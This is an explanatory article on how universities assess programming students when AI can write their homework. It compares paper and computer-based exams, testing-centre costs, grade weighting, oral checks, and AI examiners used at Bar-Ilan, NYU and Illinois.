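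The experiment also shows how a take-home mark can stop reflecting programming skill. Among students with the chatbot, those who had done better on a short background quiz built better websites. Among those with the agent, quiz scores did not predict how good the websites were, but they still predicted who understood the code.

The study used one small project and an older model, GPT-4.1, and didn't measure what students would learn over a whole term. It compared two kinds of AI help, so it can't show how either group would have done without any. The students didn't know that questions were coming, so the results apply well to a course that marks only the submitted code, but not to one with quizzes.

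### Paper or computer?

Paper exams need little equipment, and many American universities have returned to "blue books", thin booklets for handwritten answers. For programming, paper works well when students have to read code and predict its output. It works less well when they have to write code, because they can't run it. A student who ends the list-reversal loop at 0 instead of -1 would find the mistake the first time they tested the code on a computer. On paper the mistake stays, and graders have to decide how many marks to deduct for such mistakes in each of four hundred exams.

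On a locked-down computer, students can compile and test their programs but can't open a chatbot, and an autograder can mark the results. These exams can be held in an ordinary computer lab, but the University of Illinois tried this and gave up because its IT staff spent too much time switching rooms between open use and secure exams.

Illinois now has a testing centre with rooms used only for exams. Students book a slot within a period of a few days instead of all sitting the exam at once, and students from different courses sit side by side. Proctors check them in and watch the room. Armando Fox, who helped set up a similar centre at Berkeley, considers these separate sittings the key to running exams for large classes (Fox's *Computer-Based Testing at UC Berkeley*). Separate sittings also mean that all slots must be the same length, students can't bring paper crib sheets, and staff can't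 answer questions about the wording during the exam.

Students who sit the exam on Monday can tell friends what was in it. Testing centres deal with this by giving each student a different selection of questions, which Fox and Craig Zilles of Illinois say removes the advantage of overhearing what's on the exam, according to Academica's *Look to computer-based testing, not paper-based, for more effective exams*. The computer draws each question from a pool of similar ones. But equal difficulty is hard to achieve, and even in the Illinois course the pools contained slight variations. Chen and colleagues adjusted for these with a standard model from educational measurement:

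```
chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))
```

Here θ is the student's ability, *b* the question's difficulty, *a* how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, and *c* the chance of guessing correctly. Suppose *a* is 1 and guessing is impossible. A student whose ability matches a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, but only a 38 per cent chance on another question in the pool that is half a unit harder. The model can correct for this difference in difficulty once enough students have answered each question, but a new question has no data.

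### Staff, seats and money

*Reflections on 10 years of Operating a Computer-based Testing Facility* (Sosnowski, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Illinois centre handled more than 90,000 exam bookings from over 50 courses in autumn 2023, with about 60 part-time student proctors and four full-time staff. The total cost is about $2 per exam. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *History* of the centre, it now has nearly 300 computers and gives more than 200,000 exams a year.

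Proctoring costs much less per student in larger rooms, because every room needs two proctors whether it has 33 seats or 100. The cost is $1.21 per student-hour in the smallest room and 40 cents in the largest. A 700-student course with a 50-minute exam would fill a 100-seat room seven times, which would cost about $280 in proctors' wages, or $1,400 at the centre's overall rate.

But about 80 per cent of students booked the last day of their exam window, so the centre staggers the courses' final days. Zilles, West and colleagues (2019) also acknowledge, in *Every University Should Have a Computer-Based Testing Facility*, that writing the questions takes a lot of work at first. At the Ghent teachers' estimate of ten hours per assignment, an exam of four questions, each drawn from a pool of five, would take 200 hours to prepare. Short exam questions probably take less time, and teachers can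 reuse them as long as they stay off the internet.

Berkeley opened a 100-seat exam centre on 31 August 2026, three years after a pilot with one course of about 230 students. By then, the centre had booked nearly 40,000 student-hours of exams for the autumn. Those bookings would fill every seat for about 400 hours, or about 27 hours a week over a 15-week term, so one room can serve more than 20 courses.

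Testing centres are harder to keep open when demand is low. The University of Alaska Anchorage decided to close its 53-seat centre at the end of July 2026, citing a lack of money and falling demand for many of the centre's services (Dillon, 2026, *UAA permanently shuts down testing center*). An administrator there said cheating had risen fourfold in a year. The university is relying partly on software that monitors students online. This is a much weaker safeguard because a camera on one computer can easily miss a second computer.

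### What should the exam count for?

An exam protects a course mark only if it carries enough weight. Suppose homework counts for 40 per cent, the exam for 60 per cent, and the pass mark is 50. A student who hands in perfect generated homework and gets 42 on the exam receives:

```
0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 42 = 65.2
```

The student passes the course comfortably without showing enough skill to pass the exam. With full marks on homework, 17 out of 100 on the exam would be enough to pass the course. If the course also requires at least 50 on the exam, the same student fails.

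| Student | Homework | Exam | Homework 40%, exam 60% | Same, but exam must be passed | Homework 10%, exam 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, generated homework | 100 | 42 | 65.2 | fails | 47.8 |
| Ben, own homework | 70 | 55 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| Cleo, generated homework | 100 | 52 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 56.8 |

Ben did better on the exam than Ana and Cleo but gets the lowest mark under the plain 40/60 rule. Requiring a pass on the exam fails Ana but leaves Cleo ten points ahead of Ben. Cutting the weight of homework to 10 per cent nearly closes that gap.

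Requiring students to pass the exam separately makes its errors more serious. If a student can solve 60 per cent of the questions a teacher might ask, and must get three out of five independent questions right to pass, the student will fail about 32 per cent of the time. With 20 questions and ten needed to pass, the risk drops to about 13 per cent. Four short exams with combined marks are therefore fairer than one, and a second attempt also helps.

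### Practice and exam nerves

Practice helps people learn, especially when they have to recall something, come back to it after a break and get feedback. A course that moves its marks into two big exams may lose much of this practice, and Kästner, the software engineering teacher quoted earlier, objects that exams displace better teaching. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility of basing grades almost entirely on supervised assessment and keeping homework as practice, which only works for students who do homework that doesn't count towards their grade.

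Frequent short tests are a better option. When staff of Stanford's compulsory liberal education programme asked students how to reduce AI use, the students proposed "low-stakes, understanding checks every week", Weiner reports. The programme now has quizzes on the reading. These students weren't learning to program, but a weekly question on the list-reversal loop would work in much the same way, and it would take five minutes in class with no need for a testing centre.

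It is less clear whether frequent testing makes students less anxious. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *For Prospective Faculty* says that smaller, more frequent exams reduce anxiety, but that page is meant to attract courses to its centre. Sosnowski and colleagues were still researching exam anxiety there in 2024. A test worth 5 per cent may frighten students less than one worth 60, but a nervous student has to sit twelve of them.

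Disabled students have more specific objections. Some educators say handwritten exams put many learners at a disadvantage, according to Axios' *Blue books make an "out of step" campus comeback* (2026). Computers help students who can't write quickly by hand, and a purpose-built room can include wheelchair access and quieter seats. Illinois gave students who needed quiet the usual noise-cancelling earmuffs, but some became more anxious because they could hear their own breathing, so the centre now offers them headphones with sounds such as rain or waves. Students who leave its 50-minute exams for the toilet can't come back, which is hard on anyone with a medical condition unless the centre makes exceptions.

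### Cheating in the room

Illinois introduced the toilet rule because students were looking things up during breaks. Others copied notes from a phone onto their scratch paper before the exam started, while proctors were busy checking people in, so that the notes would seem to be written from memory. Students now can't write anything until the exam begins, and the colour of the scratch paper changes with each session.

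Since 2018, fewer than 0.05 per cent of exam bookings have led to a cheating case that staff could act on, or at most about 45 in a semester with 90,000 exams. These figures include only people whom proctors caught, but they are still good evidence that supervision stops the ordinary methods of cheating, which mostly involved phones, smartwatches and hidden notes.

Glasses with a built-in camera and AI assistant are harder to spot. An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) called a New Zealand case the tip of the iceberg and warned that banning the devices won't solve the problem. Programming exams have some protection because students have to type their answers and a test centre can record the screen, but copying a ten-line function from a lens takes a minute. Proctors can inspect glasses at check-in, as they already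 do with phones, though this becomes more awkward as the devices look more like ordinary prescription glasses.

### What fits into fifty minutes

Over 90 per cent of exams at the Illinois centre last 50 minutes. In that time a student can write the list reversal, find the fault in a classmate's version and perhaps write a small class. An exam that short can't test whether a student can design a database, discover in the third week of a project that the design was wrong and rebuild it. This is the strongest objection to relying on exams alone, and it applies most to the later courses, where projects teach the skills that employers want.

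After a regulator warned that assessments in the sector were "not fit for purpose", a provost argued that in-person exams would be the worst response and that pen-and-paper exams test students' skills poorly (Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026)). That is a fair criticism of a handwritten essay on software design, but it is much less convincing for a first-year course where the skill being tested is writing a correct ten-line loop without help.

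Supervised exams can allow AI. Chen and colleagues expect some future exams to test how well students program with a tool such as Copilot. On controlled computers, everyone could have the same model and the same time limit, which would remove the advantage of a better subscription. But Anand's exam trial showed that an agent may be able to answer most of the questions by itself.

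## Can students be examined on code they wrote at home?

An oral check is a short live questioning of a student about code they have handed in. Fifty minutes is too short to build a database but long enough to question a student about one. The teacher marks the student's explanation of the code, so the code can come from anywhere, including a past solution or a coding agent. In the list-reversal exercise, the teacher might point at the loop and ask what the function would return for [1, 2, 3] if its `range` ended at 0 instead of -1. A student who understands the loop will answer [3, 2], while one who never read the code has to work out on the spot how `range` counts.

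### Passing programs that students can't explain

Students had trouble answering questions about their own code before generative AI. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) studied a Finnish online JavaScript course for working adults in autumn 2020. After some exercises, students filled in a short form about the program they had just submitted. In one exercise, they wrote a function that joins a note and a pitch, so that "G" and 4 give "G4". On the form, they had to name the function's parameters, say where the parameters' values came from on the test page, and explain how returning a value differs from printing it.

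Of the 72 students whose function passed every test, 27 got at least one of the three questions wrong. On a later exercise with one loop inside another, 20 of 66 did. Almost everyone could name the parameters, but 28 per cent could not explain the difference between returning and printing. In the loop exercise, where the program printed countdowns for three rockets, several students said that the inner loop printed "Lift off!", although that line came after the countdown.

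The answers also predicted how students would do later. Students who passed the function tests and answered correctly went on to earn a median of 98 per cent of the points in the next four chapters, compared with 50 per cent for those who passed the tests but got a question wrong. For the loop exercise, the gap was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

These figures may overstate the problem a little. The form accepted any answer and counted for almost nothing, so some students probably didn't try, and many were answering in a second language. But a term's experience doesn't seem to remove the difficulty. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) cites a study in which students starting their second programming course made mistakes on simple questions about their own code about as often as complete beginners did.

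A wrong answer about a program is poor evidence that someone else wrote it, since many students can't explain programs they wrote themselves. It is better evidence that the student doesn't yet understand the code, which matters whoever wrote it. A student could paste the questions and the program into a chatbot, so instructors have to ask the questions live.

### Fifteen minutes with a teaching assistant

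*How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes a course that now works this way: Machine Learning in Production, an upper-level course at Carnegie Mellon that usually has 100 to 170 students. Students may use AI for everything except the written and oral exams, and they don't have to declare it.

Nearly every assignment used to include a written reflection, for instance on what had been difficult. Kästner dropped these because a language model could follow any description of a good answer that he came up with. Students still hand in reports, but only to help staff navigate the code, and he doesn't mind if AI writes them.

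After each assignment, every student now books a 15-minute meeting with a teaching assistant. The assignment includes example questions, and the assistants ask follow-ups. The meeting is graded pass or fail and is worth 20 per cent of the assignment's points. Students who fail can try again without losing marks. Kästner wants his assistants to be fairly strict, and quite a few students fail the first time.

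Allowing retries without penalty makes differences between assistants matter less, because a student who gets a strict one loses time instead of points. Retries also let some students pass by luck. If a student who doesn't understand the code has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one meeting, the chance of passing at least one of three is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. A student who studies the code between attempts has done what the meeting was meant to achieve.

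A student could still earn 80 per cent of an assignment's points with generated work alone, so the course has to rely on its exams to keep such work from inflating the final grade.

Kästner regrets part of the change. He believes the evidence favours frequent low-stakes work with feedback over a few big exams, but finds that AI pushes his course the other way. He used to let students regain lost points by correcting and resubmitting some assignments. Some seemed to submit generated work without thinking and then look only at the problems graders found, so resubmitting now carries a 10 per cent penalty. Many groups also gave the in-class discussion questions to a model.

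He has kept many low-stakes activities anyway, accepting that some students will pass without learning much. The alternative he has in mind is his own degree in Germany, where homework was mostly optional and one exam decided the whole grade. That suited him, but failure and drop-out rates were 50 to 80 per cent.

### The cost of asking everyone

With 20 students to each member of staff, Kästner's ratio, one round of meetings takes about five hours per person, plus retries. Larger courses have to ask less. Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, cite a study by Ellis and colleagues of an introductory computing course with 628 students, where 21 staff gave each student two five-minute oral exams. This took about 180 hours:

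```
180 hours × 60 ÷ 628 students ≈ 17 minutes per student
```

The exams took ten of those minutes, and the other seven presumably went on scheduling, changeovers and recording marks. Each staff member spent about eight and a half hours over the term, which is manageable for a course with 21 staff. One round of Kästner's longer meetings would have taken 157 hours in the same course.

Smaller courses have reported heavier loads. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, mention an instructor who spent twenty hours of an exam week on forty students. In HERDSA's *Interactive orals at scale*, university teachers describe ten-minute conversations with 230 students about lesson plans. They needed quiet rooms suitable for recording, and booking them for three weeks straight took a lot of help from administrative staff. At the July 2026 workshop, Akbar and colleagues recorded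 scale as the most consistent objection to any kind of oral assessment. Fowles and colleagues note, however, that oral exams are generally easier to prepare.

A five-minute exam is also a noisy measurement. In the 628-student course, a student's two scores correlated at only 0.34. If the exams all measure the same ability, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* exams when any two correlate at *r*:

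```
reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

With *r* = 0.34, two exams have a reliability of 0.51, and reaching the common target of 0.8 takes eight. Eight exams would have taken about 720 staff hours. These reliability estimates are probably too low, because some students really did know one topic better than the other.

Part of the noise comes from the examiners. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 introductory programming graders hardly agreed even though they shared a marking guide. They also cite one in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results in British medical exams.

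### The Bar-Ilan examiner

Sarne and colleagues tried to eliminate the hours a human examiner spends questioning students. In spring 2026 an AI examiner questioned students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The course had 247 students and three programming exercises, and students could use AI to write the code.

Nobody could change a submission after the deadline. Each student then booked a slot in an unattended room, at a computer that blocked other programs and the web. Two cameras recorded the room, and the instructor checked about five minutes of each hour.

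The exam had three questions and lasted 16 minutes, or 19 for students entitled to extra time. The clock stopped while the model prepared its next question, which usually took just under half a minute. The screen showed the student's code on one side and the dialogue on the other. Students typed every answer, although Sarne and colleagues call the exam oral.

Before the exam, staff checked the list of topics that the system had generated for each exercise. One topic was whether the code checks if the line that creates four child processes has failed. Staff removed about 15 per cent of the topics as unfair or unsuitable. During the exam, an ordinary program with no language model gave the examiner a few topics, and the examiner used one to write a question about particular lines of the student's code, which the screen highlighted.

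The examiner scored each answer from 1 to 5. A student who explained what the code did and why got a 5, and one who explained only what it did got a 3. The next question was harder after a score of 4 or more and easier after a score of 2.5 or less.

One student had written an empty function for handling signals (short messages that the operating system sends to a running program) and put the printing elsewhere. Asked why, the student gave sensible practical reasons but missed the main one, that printing inside such a function isn't safe, and got a 3. The student got a 4 on the second question, about why the program reset certain data between runs, and a 5 on the third, harder question, about how it kept its output in order when several signals were waiting. The student's oral score for the exam was 91 out of 100.

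Two further agents did the marking, and all three ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. The code reviewer saw the code but not the dialogue. The grader saw the dialogue but not the code, except for lines quoted in the questions. This was meant to keep tidy code from improving the mark for a poor explanation, and the other way round. A fixed formula then combined the two scores:

```
mark = 0.75 × oral score + 0.25 × code quality score
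```

A student with perfect code and an oral score of 40 would get 55, while one with a code score of 60 and an oral score of 92 would get 84. Generated code on its own earns much less credit than it does in Kästner's course.

The system also estimated whether the student had written the code, but only staff saw this estimate and it didn't affect the mark. One student's code looked strongly machine-generated, but the student explained a chain of six linked commands step by step and got an oral score of 92. Another student couldn't explain a `break` statement and asked for a different question, saying they hadn't written that line, but still got 69, which seems generous.

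### Results from 546 exams

The system gave 546 exams, including resits. The course's autograder barely distinguished between the students. On the second exercise, 99.4 per cent of those who took the exam had scored 90 or more on the automatic tests, but their oral scores ranged from 15 to 93.

The main results come from the third exercise, the only one for which the whole class took the AI exam. A correlation of 1 here means that two scores rank students in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

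| Scores compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Oral score and code quality | −0.073 | −0.205 to 0.063 |
| Oral score and degree grade average | 0.419 | 0.294 to 0.523 |
| Code quality and degree grade average | 0.045 | includes zero |
| Average of two oral scores and degree grade average | 0.468 | 0.353 to 0.568 |

The grade average did not include the operating systems course. A correlation of 0.419 means that the oral score accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in students' grade rankings, which is respectable for a 16-minute exam. Among the same 121 students, two oral exams predicted students' other grades about as well as the grade from another, semester-long programming course did. Sarne and colleagues set their thresholds for success before extracting the exam data, so they did not choose them to suit the results.

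The model cost at most $1.37 per exam, or $747 in all, and cloud services cost another $198. A human examiner would have spent about 146 hours on questioning alone. Building the AI system took 80 hours. In the first term, a teaching assistant also spent about 40 hours running the exams, staff spent six to nine hours checking topics, and the instructor spent about six hours on the recordings, for a total of more than 130 hours. Most of the saving would therefore come when a course reuses the system or another course adopts it.

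The code reviewer also took points off 148 of the 216 students for a fault in a file that staff had given out with the third exercise. A teacher who knew the exercise would probably have avoided this mistake. The course added seven points back to each affected student's code score. Students filed only five appeals against the oral exam, but staff upheld all of them.

### Would a human examiner agree?

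No human examined the same students on the same code, so nobody knows whether a good teacher would have given similar marks. The best evidence for the oral score is its correlation with degree grades, but this is weaker evidence that the score measures how well students understand their own code, because students with good grades tend to do well on most tests. A score that mainly measured general knowledge of operating systems, or clear writing, would also correlate with grades.

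Students who typed more got higher oral scores, which explains some of the pattern. When Sarne and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlation with grades on the third exercise fell from 0.415 to 0.349. On the first exercise, it was no longer clearly different from zero.

Questioning some students about a classmate's program as well as their own would directly test whether the exam measures how well they understand their homework. If they did equally well on both, the exam would be measuring what they knew about the subject instead.

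The lack of a link between oral scores and code quality also has more than one possible explanation. Sarne and colleagues suggest that code quality shows little about students who are allowed to use AI, but their data don't test this. The code scores weren't just noise, since a student's scores on two exercises correlated at 0.388. They could reflect how well a student used the tools, which is also a skill, though not the main one the course taught.

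When Sarne and colleagues ran the automated grader five more times on 50 of the exams, its scores for the same transcript typically varied by less than two points. But one student's scores on two different oral exams correlated at only 0.313, close to the 0.34 for human staff, although here too the exams covered different exercises. Consistent grading removes one source of noise, but three questions are still a small sample of what a student knows.

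### Two other AI examiners

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a spoken exam in a product management course at New York University's business school. Students had handed in good project analyses but often couldn't defend a single decision from them in class. A voice agent examined 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026, asking about their projects and a case from the course. Students took the exam when they liked and recorded themselves on a webcam. Grading cost between 29 and 96 cents per exam, on top of a $99 monthly subscription for the voice service. Two human graders would have cost about $750 for the first group.

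Three language models from different companies marked each transcript. In the first group they gave identical scores only 29 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini averaged 16.3 out of 20 while Anthropic's Claude averaged 13.0. The models then read one another's reasons and could revise their scores, and then all three agreed 74 per cent of the time. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the evidence led the models to change their scores, but can't rule out that the models simply shifted towards one another's scores. Even complete agreement between the models wouldn't show that a teacher would give the same mark.

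The New York agent worked from a description of each project rather than the project itself, so its questions were less specific than those at Bar-Ilan, and students could prepare for them more easily from a summary.

Challen and Zilles built a typed exam at the University of Illinois that cost about 25 cents per student. They used it with 11 students in an AI literacy course, so the questions were about ideas, not code. An interviewer agent questioned each student while a hidden evaluator directed what it asked next. Only the evaluator had the marking guide, so the interviewer couldn't give away the answers. Students got full credit only for points they made with little prompting.

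Before using the exam, Challen and Zilles tested it on simulated students played by a language model. A model told to act ignorant of a real topic tended to reveal some knowledge of it, so they invented a scientific procedure that no model could have read about. All 11 simulated students, including some who tried to trick the examiner, got the grade they were meant to get. The real conversations showed that the exam could still be improved, for example by making sure that students got credit only for ideas they had contributed themselves. Human examiners who ask leading questions face the same problem.

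One compromise is to have a model write the questions and people ask them. Sarne and colleagues cite TAMIGO, a system that supplied teaching assistants with questions for 411 students in 151 groups. The assistants still spend time questioning students, but they need less preparation and can notice when a question makes no sense.

### Rehearsed answers

A coding agent that wrote a program can also explain it to the student, predict the examiner's questions and run practice exams until the student's answers are good enough. Sarne and colleagues reply that preparing this way is a form of studying the code. Their examiner also asks why the student made a choice and what would happen if a line changed, and a memorised summary is unlikely to cover those questions.

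Their data give this some support. Each exercise drew on only 20 to 43 topics, and the most common one came up in 19 to 31 per cent of exams, so students could have passed on useful hints. But students who took the exam later did not score higher.

The argument for questioning students about code they wrote at home is stronger for large programs than for small ones. Someone who can answer unpredictable questions about a thousand lines of code has learnt a good deal, however the code was written. There are perhaps five questions worth asking about a list reversal, and a student could learn the answers in ten minutes without being able to write the loop.

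### Explaining is not writing

*Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022) cites research that found a strong correlation between writing code and explaining its purpose in plain English. According to *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021), research suggests that students usually learn to trace and explain code before they can write comparable code.

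If students learn to explain code before they can write it, some will pass an oral check on a program they can't yet write. All this research predates ChatGPT, and most of the students studied presumably learnt by writing programs themselves. The correlation between explaining and writing code may be weaker among students who have mostly read generated code, but nobody seems to have tested this.

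Whether it is enough for students to explain the code depends on the course. An operating systems course is mainly meant to teach students to understand processes and signals, so a good explanation shows most of what they were supposed to learn. A first programming course is meant to teach them to write a loop, and a student who can explain someone else's loop may still be unable to write one.

Asking students to make a small change to their code during the check would help. One question at the July workshop was how to have students modify their own homework in real time. In the list-reversal exercise, the teacher could ask the student to keep the first two elements in place and reverse the rest. A student who understands the loop puts those two elements in `result` at the start and changes the end of the `range` from -1 to 1. This takes a couple of minutes at a keyboard and tests whether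 the student can write code as well as explain it.

### Speech, nerves and language

Oral checks can reward students for speaking well. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that marking fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, warn that universities may reward speaking skills without teaching them. Kästner can reasonably answer that talking about technical work is one of his course's goals. A first programming course usually has no such goal, so its marking guide should list what the student has to know, such as why the loop ends at -1, and markers should ignore hesitation.

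Typing instead of speaking keeps accents and stammers out of the exam, but it may favour people who write quickly. Longer answers scored higher at Bar-Ilan, which could be a sign of this, though longer answers are often better. Time ran out in 47 of the 461 exams that Sarne and colleagues analysed. On the third exercise, the students who ran out of time had a median score of 83, against 88 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

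Students at Bar-Ilan could choose between Hebrew and English, and 22 of them took at least one exam in English. On the third exercise, the median was 82 in English and 88 in Hebrew. The students who chose English also had lower grades overall, and Sarne and colleagues could no longer detect a difference after adjusting for this, but only 20 exams on that exercise were in English. One student appealed because switching between the two languages had garbled an answer. Most courses don't offer a choice, so students with a different first language have to explain themselves under time pressure in the language of teaching.

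Fowles and colleagues list examiner bias and anxiety about personal confrontation among the drawbacks of oral exams. The anxiety may ease with practice. Challen and Zilles cite courses of hundreds of students in which stress fell after the first oral exam. Kästner points out that written exams also make students anxious, and that formal arrangements for disabled students can cover both kinds of exam.

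An AI examiner can detect distress only if the student types it. The Bar-Ilan system would end the exam without a grade and alert a teaching assistant if a student wrote that they were panicking or couldn't go on. Nobody did, perhaps because nobody panicked, or because people who panic don't type that into an exam. When Sarne and colleagues exported their data, 21 students had handed in the third exercise but hadn't taken the exam. Their median grade average was 78.7, against 83.0 for those who had taken it. Some of the 21 may have avoided the exam because they were nervous or because they couldn't explain their code.

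Students' opinions of the AI exam also depended on practice. Those who took it on the first exercise rated it lower than they had expected to, but ratings rose after the third exercise, when almost everyone was taking it for the second time. The students who answered both of those later surveys had higher scores than the rest, so some of the improvement may be limited to them. Still, an ungraded practice exam would be a cheap precaution, at $1.37 per student or about $340 for all 247.
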